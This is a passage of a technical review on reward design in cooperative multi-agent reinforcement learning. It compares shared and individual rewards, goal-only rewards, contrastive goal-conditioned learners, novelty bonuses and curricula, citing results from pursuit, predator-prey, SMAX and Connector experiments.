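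The pursuers trained for 125,000 episodes while their speed fell from 1.2 times the evader's to 0.4 times. At the start, a single pursuer was fast enough to catch the evader, so captures were common before the team had learned to cooperate. Grupen thus dealt with the scarcity of a goal reward by changing the task over time without changing the reward. In a related experiment in the same thesis, a team trained with a similar schedule still captured the evader at half its speed, whereas every competing method failed below 0.8 times the evader's speed.

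With the shared reward, the pursuers kept up their success rate until they had only half the evader's speed. With the individual reward, the success rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, the point where running straight at it stops working. Grupen found that these pursuers coordinated no better than if each had greedily chased the evader on its own.

The shared reward worked by making supporting roles worth learning. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The individual reward would have given the herders nothing for this. When Grupen forced all three pursuers to use the same policy, which rules out fixed roles, the success rate dropped steeply once their speed fell below 0.9 of the evader's. More frequent rewards may also explain part of the shared reward's advantage, since each pursuer was rewarded for its teammates'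 captures as well as its own.

Results from the predator-prey game suggest the opposite. In *The impact of sociality regimes on heterogeneous cooperative-competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Zhao and Hernández-Orallo (2024) compared selfish agents, which learn from their own rewards, with egalitarian agents, which weight everyone's rewards equally, and altruistic agents, which favour their teammates' rewards. They scaled the weights so that the sum of all rewards did not depend on the regime. Predator teams earned about 100% more when selfish than when egalitarian, and over 400% more than when altruistic. Prey teams earned about 40% and 100% more, respectively. The pattern was similar whether or not the members of a team were alike.

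The results most likely conflict because a hunter can succeed alone in some experiments but not in others. Suppose a chaser and a blocker together catch the prey in 60% of episodes, with the chaser always making the catch, while two chasers succeed in only 20% and make half the catches each. With an individual reward of 1 per catch, the blocker earns 0 and could earn 0.1 by chasing, so it stops blocking. With a shared reward, it earns 0.6 by blocking and 0.2 by chasing. If two chasers already succeed in 90% of episodes, a blocker can improve little on that, so the shared reward mostly adds noise.

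In the usual predator-prey game, one touch is enough for a reward, which suits selfish learners. But Grupen's pursuers were too slow to catch the evader alone. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option whenever a task allows it.

The studies also used different measures. Grupen counted successful hunts against an evader that never learned. Zhao and Hernández-Orallo compared rewards, which for a predator team depend partly on how well the opposing team has learned to escape. Where play continues after a touch, the total reward also includes repeated touches, so it can double even if the share of episodes with a capture does not rise.

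### Chasers and blockers

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui et al. varied how much the predators needed each other's help and whether they shared the reward. One, two or three predators chased one prey in a square for up to 30 seconds, and the predators' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. A capture gave a reward of 1, either to every predator or only to the one that made it, and leaving the square carried a penalty of 1. The predators and the prey learned independently for a million episodes, using deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate Q-values).

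Predators at least as fast as the prey succeeded in almost every episode, even alone, and sharing the reward didn't change this. Slow predators rarely succeeded alone, but their success rate rose with their number. To see whether they were cooperating, Tsutsui et al. compared this rise with what independent hunters would achieve. For example, if one predator succeeded in 10% of episodes, two hunting independently would succeed in 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Pairs with a shared reward succeeded much more often than this calculation predicted, but pairs with individual rewards did not.

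The predators' routes explain the difference. With individual rewards, both members of a pair followed the prey around, and maps of where they spent their time correlated with the prey's map at 0.83 and 0.78. With a shared reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01, because one predator chased while the other stayed in its own part of the square and blocked the prey's escape. These roles came from rewarding only the capture and using a prey too fast for one predator to catch, without any designer assigning the roles or rewarding blocking.

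With three slow predators, however, success was similar under both rewards. Even selfish predators sometimes cut off the prey by using the edges of the square and one another's movements, and Tsutsui et al. suggest that this may be why. The edges may also explain why a lone predator with the same acceleration as its prey nearly always caught it here, while Grupen's pursuers needed teamwork at equal speed on a plane without edges. Whether predators need to act together therefore depends on the arena as well as on speed.

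Tsutsui et al. also let ten people control the prey with a joystick. Larger groups of predators were again more successful, so what they had learned was not limited to the prey they had trained against. There is weaker evidence about how reliably the roles emerge. The ten random seeds in the computer tests varied only the starting positions of agents that had already finished training, so the small error bars don't show how often a newly trained pair would discover blocking.

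### Acting on joint values

Relative overgeneralisation can also affect agents that have access to the value of every joint action. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, which keeps one table of values for a team's joint actions. Two predators hunted two prey on 5×5 and 8×8 grids. Each agent had five actions, so a pair had 25 joint actions.

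Each predator received a reward of 100 for being in a cell where a capture took place and lost 5 per step. Atif and colleagues added potential-based shaping, in which a predator's potential was the negative of its distance to the nearest prey. Independent learners used their own rewards, while central learners used the sum of their team's rewards. An episode ended after two captures or 200 steps.

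In the main version of central learning, each agent chose its action by averaging the joint table over its partner's five actions, each weighted 20%, as in the calculation at the start of the section. In the example with c = 10, an agent with a perfect joint table would still rate hunting at −6 and waiting at −2. If both agents instead took the best joint action in the table, they would hunt together and earn 10.

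On the 5×5 grid, with faster prey and predators that never tired, acting on the best joint action cut the average time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7, or by 42%. In the other 5×5 settings it helped little or not at all, and in one it added 5.7 steps. On the 8×8 grid, captures took 6% to 15% longer in every setting.

This is probably because the larger grid left too much of the table empty. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so actions the team had never tried looked best, as Koenig and Simmons described for step costs. In 80% to 94% of visits on the 8×8 grid, the highest-rated joint action was one the team had never tried, compared with 14% to 27% on the 5×5 grid. On the larger grid, the team was therefore mostly acting on starting values rather than learned ones. Even 200,000 episodes were not enough to explore the about 11.3 million possible states.

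Shaping changed how the methods compared. With shaping, when both teams used the same method at equal speed, hunts took 7.6 more steps with central learning than with independent learning on the 5×5 grid and 5.6 fewer on the 8×8 grid. Without shaping, the gap was at most 1.4 steps on either grid. Shaping may have changed which equilibrium the agents reached. The tests without shaping covered only equal speed, and some of the unshaped agents on the 5×5 grid were still improving when Atif and colleagues compared the methods.

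They also separated the effect of sharing the reward from that of the joint table. On the 5×5 grid at equal speed, sharing the reward lengthened hunts by 3.3 steps and the joint table added another 4.3. On the 8×8 grid, sharing the reward shortened hunts by 4.9 to 10.9 steps in five of six settings. But the prey team also switched to a shared reward and may have become worse at escaping, so the shorter hunts don't necessarily mean that sharing the reward helped the predators.

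### How much a small hunt can settle

On a small grid, researchers can inspect every value and trace a result to its cause. Atif and colleagues traced an apparent difference between independent and central learners to how each broke ties. In the usual code, an independent learner that rates several actions equally takes the first one on its list, a move to the right, while a central learner picks among them at random. With this code, hunts at equal speed on the 8×8 grid were 5.5 steps shorter between independent learners than between central learners. When both methods broke ties at random, hunts between independent learners were 5.6 steps longer. The difference was statistically significant both times, and the agents had passed a test against random opponents. A careful comparison of rewards could go wrong in the same way if the code for the two rewards differed in some other detail.

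Fast captures are also poor evidence of teamwork. On the 5×5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 of 24 combinations of method and setting. But they were on opposite sides of the prey less often than random predators in 21 of the 24, and only two combinations produced pairs that gained more from hunting together than their members gained with random partners. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce this pattern. Predators that were slower than the prey made joint catches less often, although Atif and colleagues had predicted that they would coordinate more, as earlier work on collaborative hunting had found.

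A small hunt can show that an effect is possible, such as a penalty of 2 stopping QMIX from learning or a shared reward producing a blocker. It reveals little about how common either effect would be with more agents, larger spaces or real robots, because the outcome can change with a wall, a slightly faster prey or three more rows of squares. The grid study also does not settle what role joint action plays, since one predator could always capture a prey alone. Atif and colleagues wrote a version in which each capture needs two predators but did not run it.

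## Experiments in which agents learn from the goal alone

Grupen's pursuers could learn from a rare capture reward because, at the start of training, each moved fast enough to catch the evader alone. Without an easier starting task, a team needs another way to learn before its first success. It can learn from failed episodes, which show which actions led to which states even without a reward.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

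Suppose three soldiers fight three enemies, and the goal is to bring the enemies' total health to zero. The total starts at 1.0, falls to 0.8 by step 20 and to 0.5 by step 40, and the last soldier dies at step 45. Under a goal-only reward, the return is 0, the same as if the soldiers had run away.

Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2017, treats a result that was reached in an episode as if it had been the goal. For example, if total enemy health reaches 0.5 at step 40, the episode counts as a success at that step, and the actions before it become examples of how to reach 0.5. The team still fights every battle with the goal of reducing total enemy health to zero, and the substitute goals appear only in training.

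This helps more when the goals the team reaches are similar to the one it wants. A robot that has to walk to a point eight metres north but ends up three metres east has still learned something about walking to points. In the battle, however, a reckless charge might be the quickest way to reach 0.5 but never lead to 0.

### Two encoders and a distance

Contrastive learning uses the relabelled episodes to estimate how likely a goal is to follow an action. Eysenbach and colleagues developed the method for single agents in 2022, and Nimonkar and colleagues brought it to teams in September 2025 as Independent Contrastive RL. It trains two neural networks, called encoders. One, φ, turns an agent's observation o and action a into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The other, ψ, turns a goal g into a point in the same space. The score of an action for a goal is minus the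 distance between the two points:

f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

To train the encoders, the program draws a moment from a stored episode and pairs one agent's observation and action with a goal that the team reached later in that episode. This is a positive pair. It picks the later state k steps ahead with a probability proportional to γᵏ, so nearer states come up more often. The goals from the other samples in the batch serve as negatives. The InfoNCE loss then measures how well the score picks out the true goal:

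loss = −log [ exp f(oᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(oᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

In the failed battle, a soldier shot at an enemy at step 15, and the team later reached 0.5. Suppose the only negative is 1.0, from a battle in which the soldiers fled and never hit anyone. If the point for the shot starts out equally far from both goals, the fraction in the brackets is ½ and the loss is 0.69. Training pulls the shot towards 0.5 and pushes it away from 1.0. Once the distances are 0.5 and 2, the fraction is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. (The full loss also runs the comparison the other way, asking which of several actions led to a given goal.)

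If training is perfect, the exponential of the score f is proportional to the discounted probability that the goal follows the action. If one action's point is 0.7 closer to the goal than another's, that action is about twice as likely to lead to the goal, since e^0.7 is about 2. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

The soldiers have never brought the enemies' health to zero, so the score for that goal is an extrapolation. If the goal encoder places 0 beyond 0.5 on the line from 1.0 to 0.5, shooting will score better than fleeing, and the team will shoot more. The team may then bring the enemies' health down to 0.3, which gives the encoders an example closer to 0. However, the goal encoder is not guaranteed to place 0 there. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL*, which analyses the single-agent version, argues that the learned representations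 act as an implicit reward that favours exploration until the agent reaches the goal and exploitation afterwards.

The method does little to assign credit among agents. If one soldier stands still while the other two shoot, the idle soldier's action also forms a positive pair with 0.5. As with a shared reward, only many more episodes can separate that soldier's effect from its partners'. Training is also slightly more centralised than the name "independent" suggests, because the achieved goal comes from the whole team's observations.

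### Battles that other learners never won

Nimonkar and colleagues tested the method on SMAX, a fast imitation of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran their own for 50 million steps. They gave all the competing methods the same goal-only reward. The table shows each method's highest average win rate during training.

| Battle | Independent Contrastive RL | MAPPO | IPPO |
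|---|---|---|---|
| 3m: three marines a side | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 8m: eight marines a side | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s3z: two stalkers and three zealots a side | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s_v_5z: three stalkers against five zealots | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h_v_8z: six hydralisks against eight zealots | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The two sparse-reward methods they also ran on 2s3z, MASER and LAGMA, reached 0.01 and 0.

MAPPO's average win rate of 0.36 on the smallest battle has a standard deviation of 0.49. Two runs with a win rate of 0.9 and three with no wins would produce these figures. MAPPO can probably learn this battle from a goal-only reward if it happens to win early.

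The methods' settings were not equally well suited to the goal-only reward. Nimonkar and colleagues did not tune their own method, but they took the settings for IPPO and MAPPO from the benchmark's makers, who had tuned them for each task, probably with its usual, more frequent reward. MAPPO still never won on 2s3z when they tried to help it explore by adding noise to its actions, adding noise to its network's parameters, or rewarding unpredictable actions. They tested several strengths of action noise and of the unpredictability reward.

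Using the highest score from a whole training run favors methods whose performance fluctuates. Nimonkar and colleagues therefore used both the best and the final scores to estimate the chance that their method beats MAPPO on a randomly chosen battle. The estimate was 94% with the best scores and 86% with the final ones (95% confidence interval 73% to 95%).

Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the test in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, comparing Independent Contrastive RL with a variant they introduced, Contrastive PPO. With ten seeds and 80 million steps on six SMAX battles, Independent Contrastive RL had a normalised win rate of 0.84, averaged over the middle half of the results. This is valuable support because the researchers had a competing method and no reason to make the older one look good.

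The result was weaker in two further tasks, where the types of unit and their starting positions change from episode to episode. Independent Contrastive RL learned faster than MAPPO on both and had better final results with ten units a side, but MAPPO had better final results with five. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness made the reward-driven learners explore more widely. It may also have sometimes given a clumsy team the better units, producing occasional wins that MAPPO could learn from.

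### Tag and walking robots

In the tag game, where a touch by any one predator counts as success, the commanded goal was a distance of zero between the prey and the nearest predator. With three predators, the best average return during training was 4,705 for Independent Contrastive RL and 3,643 for IPPO. With six, the best returns were 16,294 and 5,159, respectively. Predators often touch the prey by chance, so the game doesn't test learning before a first success, and Nimonkar and colleagues used it mainly to check that the method worked. But the gap was much larger with six predators, which suggests that Independent Contrastive RL works well with more teammates.

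They also split the control of simulated robots among several agents, one for each limb. The task was to walk to a random point up to ten metres away. The four-legged "ant" spent 271 of 1,000 steps within half a metre of its target, compared with 7 under IPPO. The "half-cheetah" spent 902 steps there, and none under IPPO. The humanoid spent only 3, so it had hardly learned the task.

A single contrastive learner controlling the whole body did as well as multiple agents on the half-cheetah, with 903 steps, and somewhat worse on the ant, with 235. Dividing the body among agents therefore helped at most modestly on these two robots. Most of the advantage over IPPO came from the learning method.

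### Before the first win

Nimonkar and colleagues watched the agents fight at different stages of training on 2s3z. At first the agents fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy killed them. Later they stood still and shot at whoever approached. By 2 million steps they had tried several distinct strategies but, according to the paper, had not yet won. At 4 million steps they retreated between shots and concentrated fire on one enemy, two techniques familiar to human players. By 8 million steps they moved as a group. The stalkers attacked from a distance while the zealots fought at close range, although all the agents shared one network. IPPO's agents behaved more or less at random throughout.

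The timing is uncertain, because a separate set of results for the same battle gives a win rate of 8% at 1 million steps. For 5 million steps, the paper gives 60% in one place and 33% in another, so the results may come from different runs. If the 8% is right, the agents developed most of these tactics after their first wins, and they learned without winning for less time than the description suggests. That would still leave unexplained why the team won within a million steps when IPPO never won in 50 million.

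Hindsight relabelling alone doesn't explain the contrastive learner's results. On 2s3z, Nimonkar and colleagues replaced this learner with four others that also relabel goals, and compared them after 8 million steps.

| Learner | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Contrastive learning with two encoders | 0.82 |
| Imitation of the actions that led to each reached goal | 0.38 |
| A classifier with one network in place of the two encoders | 0.31 |
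| The same kind of classifier, trained step by step from its own estimates | 0.16 |
| Ordinary hindsight relabelling | 0 |

Imitation was ahead of the contrastive learner at 4 million steps, by 0.33 to 0.18, but improved little after that. The single-network classifier differs from the contrastive learner only in using one network instead of two encoders, so its lower score supports the claim that separate representations of actions and goals matter. The comparison covers one battle and about a sixth of the full training time, and some slower learners might have caught up with more training.

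A small change to the encoder's input mattered just as much. Game units choose among separate actions, such as "attack enemy 2", and contrastive learners usually give the encoder only the action the agent chose. Nimonkar and colleagues instead gave it the agent's probabilities for all the actions. With the usual input, the team never won on 2s3z.

All these tests used the same reward and the same battle, but the win rate ranged from 0 to 0.95. How hard it is to learn from a goal-only reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward. A random team's chance of success limits learners that learn only from success much more than it limits those that can also learn from what happened in a failed attempt.

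### How much the goal gives away

Total enemy health, which defines the goal in these battles, also measures progress, because every shot that hits lowers it. A designer who wanted an incremental reward for damage would use the same number. The contrastive learner gets no reward for damage, but it trains on examples of actions followed by more or less damage. IPPO and MAPPO trained only on wins and losses, so they had different information to learn from, although all the methods had the same reward.

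Nimonkar and colleagues reply with another test on 2s3z, using the team's full observation as the goal. They took an arbitrary state from an earlier episode, set every enemy's health to zero and used the result as the team's goal. The team did even better than with total health as the goal. The researchers conclude that the method may not need a designer to pick out the relevant quantity, and suggest that the full observation contains useful information that the total leaves out.

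The test supports that conclusion for one battle, but it doesn't address the objection about progress. The full observation still contains the enemies' health, now listed separately for each one, so the learner has more information about progress than before. Someone also had to know which entries to set to zero.

A stricter test would describe each state only as "won" or "not won". Before the first win, every achieved goal in a batch would be "not won". The positive and negative goals would be identical, so in a batch of 256 the fraction in the InfoNCE loss would be 1/256 whatever the encoders did. The other half of the loss, which compares actions, would be lowest when every action was equally close to the goal. The encoders would learn nothing about how to win, just as a policy-gradient learner learns nothing from a batch in which every reward is zero.

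The agents learn from a goal-only reward, but they also need a description of the goal that distinguishes one failure from another. This is a weaker requirement than an incremental reward, because the designer doesn't have to decide what each point of damage is worth. The team also can't increase its return by doing damage and then losing. IPPO's agents could also see the health of nearby enemies, but they weren't trained to predict how it would change. Part of the contrastive learner's advantage therefore comes from using information that IPPO's agents had but didn't use.

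For gathering, the number of items collected would be a natural way to describe the goal. A team that had collected at most four of five items could then learn which actions lead to higher counts. It is less clear whether the team would also learn to take the risky route to the fifth item, since it would have reached high counts mostly by the safe route.

### Bonuses for novelty

Novelty bonuses, such as the one Iqbal and Sha use, also let agents learn before the first success. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues, 2022) measures novelty by prediction error. A network predicts what an agent will observe next, and the agent's bonus grows with the size of the error. Familiar places become predictable, so their bonuses shrink.

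In their task, agents received the task reward only when all of them were near their assigned landmarks at once. Either all the agents had to reach the same distant landmark, or they had to split between two landmarks on opposite sides. The agents learned with COMA, a centralised method that compares each agent's action with the other actions that agent could have taken. The table gives the final scores for four agents, scaled so that 1 is the highest.

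| Bonus | Same landmark | Different landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Error in predicting the agent's own observation | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Error in predicting the whole team's observations | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Smallest error among the agents' predictors | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Own error plus team error, from one shared network | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Each entry comes from only five runs, with 90% intervals of up to ±0.32, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the smallest-error bonus scored 0 in the first task, where agents without a bonus scored 0.41, and ranked second in the other task. A bonus can therefore make a goal-only task harder if it encourages the wrong kind of exploration. Delos Reyes and colleagues explain that agents can explore separately when they are all heading for the same place, but in the split task they must consider what their partners have already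 seen.

A bonus for the whole team has the same credit problem as a shared reward. Two recent methods try to give each agent its own signal. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) compares the likelihood of an agent's actual observation with that of a counterfactual one. This isolates the agent's contribution to the team's exploration, much as a difference reward isolates its contribution to the score. *MIR* (2025) rewards an agent when its teammates observe something new, so an agent could earn a bonus by, for example, opening a door for a partner.

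Novelty bonuses are also added rewards, and they lack the potential-based form that would leave the best policies unchanged. Delos Reyes and colleagues capped the bonus at 0.05 per step, so twenty steps of maximum novelty were worth as much as one point of task reward. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem, in which the team's reward drops when one agent explores, and its partners may abandon good cooperative behaviour because it seems to have stopped working.

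The method keeps the task and novelty rewards separate. For each action, it calculates how much the action improves on the team's previous task performance and how far the agent's expected novelty exceeds a budget. It then trains on the smaller of the two numbers, so novelty can't make up for an action that harms the task. The budget rises when an episode has both high novelty and a task return above the team's recent standard.

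This protects a team that can already do part of the task, but it helps less before the first success. If every return so far is zero, no episode can beat the standard, so the novelty budget stays at its initial value. The bonus can still push agents to explore up to that limit, so the initial value matters in a goal-only task.

### Generated subgoals and easier tasks

MASER picks subgoals for individual agents from the team's stored experience. LAGMA guides the team along whole sequences of states that earlier led to reward. Both methods need a way to tell which past states were worth reaching. Nimonkar and colleagues point out that LAGMA's search for goals begins only after the team has met a reward. Without the bonuses for individual enemies used in the original tests, both methods may have had too little information to identify useful states in 2s3z, so their near-zero scores are weak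 evidence of how they perform with the rewards they were designed for.

A curriculum makes the first success likely by starting with easier versions of the task, without changing the reward. Suppose four agents receive a reward of 1 when each stands on a different landmark, and 0 otherwise. If each agent starts a step or two away and reaches its landmark by chance half the time, independently of the others, all four succeed in one episode in 16. If they start far away and each has a 5% chance, all four succeed in one episode in 160,000.

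Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, automated the progression. Their method, VACL, sorts tasks into solved, active and unsolved by the team's current success rate. When an active task becomes solved, VACL creates new tasks close to it by slightly shifting the starting positions and goals, so training spreads outwards from the easy tasks. It also begins with few agents and adds more. With 100 agents, the team covered 98% of the landmarks. This is impressive for a sparse reward, but the figure is an average over landmarks, and a team that always left two of the 100 uncovered would score the same without ever completing the task.

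The CCL method of Lin and colleagues evolves its tasks by combining and altering earlier ones. At first, the average distance between agents and their goals is about 1% of the size of the task space. The method can change one agent's part of a task without changing another's, which helps if some agents have progressed faster than others. It also brings back some old tasks so that the team doesn't forget them.

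Lin and colleagues compared CCL with other methods on five tasks, using a 0/1 reward and three random seeds. CCL succeeded in 95% to 99% of episodes, VACL in 90% to 95%, and MAPPO without a curriculum in at most 2%. Three seeds are too few to show whether CCL is better than VACL, but the gap between either curriculum and plain MAPPO is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear why CCL picks good tasks. According to the paper, the best training tasks are those the team completes about half the time. But the printed formula for a task's fitness is

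f = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|r − 0.5|))

where r is the success rate. This gives 0.5 for a task the team completes half the time and 0.73 for one it always or never completes, so it favours the tasks that the text calls least useful. Removing the minus sign in the exponent would reverse the order, so this may be a misprint.

CCL also trains its agents with MAPPO, so the curriculum turned a learner that almost never succeeded into one that nearly always did, although Lin and colleagues also added an attention mechanism to help the agents coordinate. The designer still has to supply knowledge about the task, namely a way to vary it and a starting set of versions that untrained agents can solve. This is easy in the landmark tasks, because a simulator can put an agent anywhere. In a battle, the designer would have to find a smaller or weaker enemy that the team could beat and, by doing so, learn something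 about beating the real one.

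## Experiments in which only the reward differs

In the battles where contrastive learning beat IPPO, both learners had the same goal-only reward, so those battles compared only the learners. To measure the effect of the reward, an experimenter has to train one team under each reward and keep the task, the learner and its settings fixed. Returns under different rewards aren't comparable, so the experimenter also has to evaluate every team on the same measure, such as its win rate. If the win rates differ by more than chance would explain, the reward caused the difference.

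Osman and colleagues, who repeated the contrastive learner's battles, also compared several rewards by training IPPO with each on two tasks.

### Seven rewards for two tasks

The first task is Connector, a grid game in which each agent must travel from its own starting square to its own target square, leaving a trail that the other agents cannot cross. An agent that takes the shortest route can therefore block a partner. The experiment used a 10×10 grid with ten agents and up to 100 steps per episode. The team wins only if all ten reach their targets. The second task is the randomised SMAX battle with ten units on each side.

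| Reward, with the paper's name for it | What earns it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Connector, "Dense" | +1 when an agent connects, −0.03 for each step it remains unconnected | Incremental, with a step cost |
| Connector, "Negative Distance" | At every step, minus the agent's distance from its target in squares | Distance |
| Connector, "On Connection" | +1 when an agent connects | Incremental |
| Connector, "Sparse" | +1 to every agent when all are connected at once | Goal-only |
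| Battle, "Dense" | Damage to enemies at each step, and a bonus for winning | Incremental in small pieces, plus a goal reward |
| Battle, "Death Triggered" | An equal amount for each enemy killed, and a bonus for winning | Incremental, plus a goal reward |
| Battle, "Sparse" | The result of the battle | Goal-only |

The paper describes seven rewards, four for Connector and three for the battle. On Connector, the program adds up the agents' rewards and gives every agent the total, so all four rewards are shared.

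The name "Dense" is misleading for Connector's reward, because the penalty of 0.03 is the same wherever the agent is. The penalty encourages the agent to reach its target quickly but doesn't indicate which moves bring it closer, although Osman and colleagues describe the reward as pushing each agent towards its target at every step.

An untrained team very rarely earns the goal-only reward. If each agent connects in 30% of episodes, independently of the others, the team's odds of earning it are the same as those of the team that had to gather ten items. The standard training run of 80 million steps contains 800,000 full-length episodes, so an untrained team would earn the goal-only reward about five times. Under On Connection, it would earn some reward in nearly every episode.

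On Connection has a different weakness, which it shares with rewards per item in gathering. A policy that always connects nine agents, and so never wins, earns more than one that connects all ten half the time and seven otherwise. A low win rate under this reward could therefore mean that the team learned the behaviour that earns more reward.

### Rewards against descriptions of the goal

Osman and colleagues made a parallel comparison by varying the description of the goal, using their own learner, Contrastive PPO. It trains two encoders, as the earlier contrastive learner does, and an action's score Q is again minus the distance between the action's point and the goal's. But it learns only from fresh episodes, and it compares each action with the average of what the agent might have done:

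A(o, a, g) = Q(o, a, g) − Σ π(a′ | o, g) · Q(o, a′, g)

Suppose an agent has three actions with scores of −1, −2 and −3, and takes them with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. The average score is −1.75, so the first action has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 and −1.25. PPO then uses these advantages, which are calculated without any reward, to make the first action more likely and the other two less likely, within its usual limit on the size of an update.

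On Connector, the four goals were each agent's distance from its target, the team's average distance, the fraction of agents connected, and the coordinates of the target square. In the battle, the three goals were zero total enemy health, zero health for each enemy separately, and no enemies left alive.

On both tasks, the gap between the best and worst reward was far larger than the gap between the best and worst goal. Osman and colleagues conclude that design mistakes matter much less for goals than for rewards. They suggest that designers could perhaps skip reward design in tasks where agents choose from a discrete set of actions.

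However, the default goal on Connector is itself a distance, so its designer has to assume that nearer is better, just as the designer of a distance reward does. In one of the paper's single-agent tasks, a maze with a locked door, the goal is a progress score from 0 to 1 that combines the distance from key to door with the distance from player to exit. Designing that score requires as much care as designing a shaped reward.

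The results with coarser goals weaken this objection somewhat. The fraction of agents connected doesn't include distances and changes only when an agent connects, so it gives the same information about progress as the On Connection reward. Osman and colleagues report that even goals this coarse worked relatively well.

But none of the goals is as coarse as the goal-only reward. The fraction connected distinguishes nine connections from eight, and the fraction of enemies alive distinguishes one survivor from five. A goal as coarse as that reward would be just "won" or "not won", and a contrastive learner would learn nothing from it until its first win. Some of the wider spread among rewards may therefore come from including this reward, which has no counterpart among the goals.

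IPPO's win rate on the same task changed greatly when only the reward changed. Results from two separate papers also suggest that the reward matters, though this evidence is weaker because the papers used different settings. In tests by Nimonkar and colleagues, IPPO never won the SMAX battles 3m, 8m and 6h_v_8z with a goal-only reward. In the other paper, IPPO with the damage reward roughly matched Contrastive PPO over six battles that included those three.

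The choice of reward matters less when an agent can find the goal with either one. In the single-agent mazes, PPO eventually performed equally well with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and with a reward that also subtracted 0.01 for each step and each collision with a wall.

### What happened on larger grids

Osman and colleagues also compared Contrastive PPO, using the distance goal, with IPPO, using the "Dense" reward, on Connector grids of increasing size. The last two columns of the table show how often each agent would have to connect to produce these win rates if the agents succeeded independently.

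| Grid | Agents | Contrastive PPO wins | IPPO wins | Implied rate per agent, Contrastive PPO | Implied rate per agent, IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 3 | About 91% | About 91% | 97% | 97% |
| 10×10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% | 93% | 91% |
| 15×15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% | 91% | 80% |

IPPO's win rate is close to zero on the largest grid, but each of its agents may still connect four times out of five. With 23 agents, a moderate difference in individual skill produces an 18-fold difference in wins. The real rates per agent could differ from these estimates because agents block one another.

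Osman and colleagues propose two causes for the widening gap. The first is the length of the routes. IPPO learns the value of a square partly from its own estimate for the next one, so errors accumulate as information about a distant connection passes back from estimate to estimate. A contrastive learner instead trains directly on states that the team reached later in the same episode. The second is that connections become rarer as the grid grows. IPPO's value network has to predict returns that are nearly all close to zero, while a contrastive learner only has to distinguish better episodes from worse ones.

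The second explanation doesn't quite fit the "Dense" reward, which gives 23 unconnected agents a total penalty of 0.69 per step. With γ = 0.99, a team that connects nobody in 225 steps has a return of about −62. If one agent connects at step 50, the return rises by only about 2. The returns are far from zero, but they differ so little that IPPO would still have trouble learning from them.

The growing gap could also come partly from a third cause, the difference between shared and individual feedback. IPPO's reward is the total for the whole team, whereas the default goal gives each agent its own distance. If the results of 23 agents vary equally and independently, an agent's 22 partners account for 96% of the variation in its IPPO reward. On the 10×10 grid, goals that gave every agent the same team-wide number also worked relatively well, so ten agents did not need individual feedback. Osman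 and colleagues report no such test for 23 agents.

This comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the reward, so it can't show that the reward caused IPPO's decline. Training IPPO on the largest grid under all four rewards would be a better test.

### The same tasks with and without checkpoints

In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested an exploration method, CMAE, on two versions of several tasks, one with a goal-only reward and one with incremental rewards added. CMAE looks for rare values of a few state variables and trains the agents to reach them together. In one task, two agents have to push a heavy box to the wall of a 15×15 grid. The agents and the box can be arranged in about 11.4 million ways, but the box alone has only 225 positions, so CMAE can search those first.

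In the goal-only version, ordinary Q-learning never moved the box to the wall within 3 million steps, while CMAE always did. The second version added 0.1 for each of up to six checkpoints on the way to the wall. For this version, Liu and colleagues report total reward, which isn't directly comparable with a success rate. But if finishing still earns 1, a team can score at most 1.6, or 0.6 if it doesn't finish. Q-learning's average of 1.58 then means that it finished at least 98% of the time. CMAE averaged 1.38, which means it finished between 78% and 86% of the time. The checkpoints may have slightly hurt CMAE, which didn't need them, but with only five runs per version, the drop could also be chance.

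In another task, Island, even a small incremental reward mattered. Two agents fight a wolf that neither can defeat alone, and the team receives 300 for defeating it. The second version adds 1 whenever the wolf loses energy. The wolf has eight units of energy, so this adds at most 8 unless the wolf can recover. A team therefore gains little from wounding the wolf without defeating it. Q-learning never won without the extra rewards. With them it averaged 87, which corresponds to winning roughly 27% of episodes, although the results varied widely between runs.

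The StarCraft results are easier to compare because Liu and colleagues report win rates for both rewards. With the goal-only reward, the team earned 1 for winning. With the incremental reward, it earned 1 for damaging an enemy, lost 1 when its own health fell, and earned 200 for winning.

| Battle | QMIX, goal-only | QMIX, with damage rewards | CMAE, goal-only | CMAE, with damage rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
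| Three marines a side | 0% | 97.9% | 47.7% | 98.7% |
| Two marines against one zealot | 0% | 97.1% | 44.3% | 98.2% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 0% | 75.0% | 0% | 81.3% |

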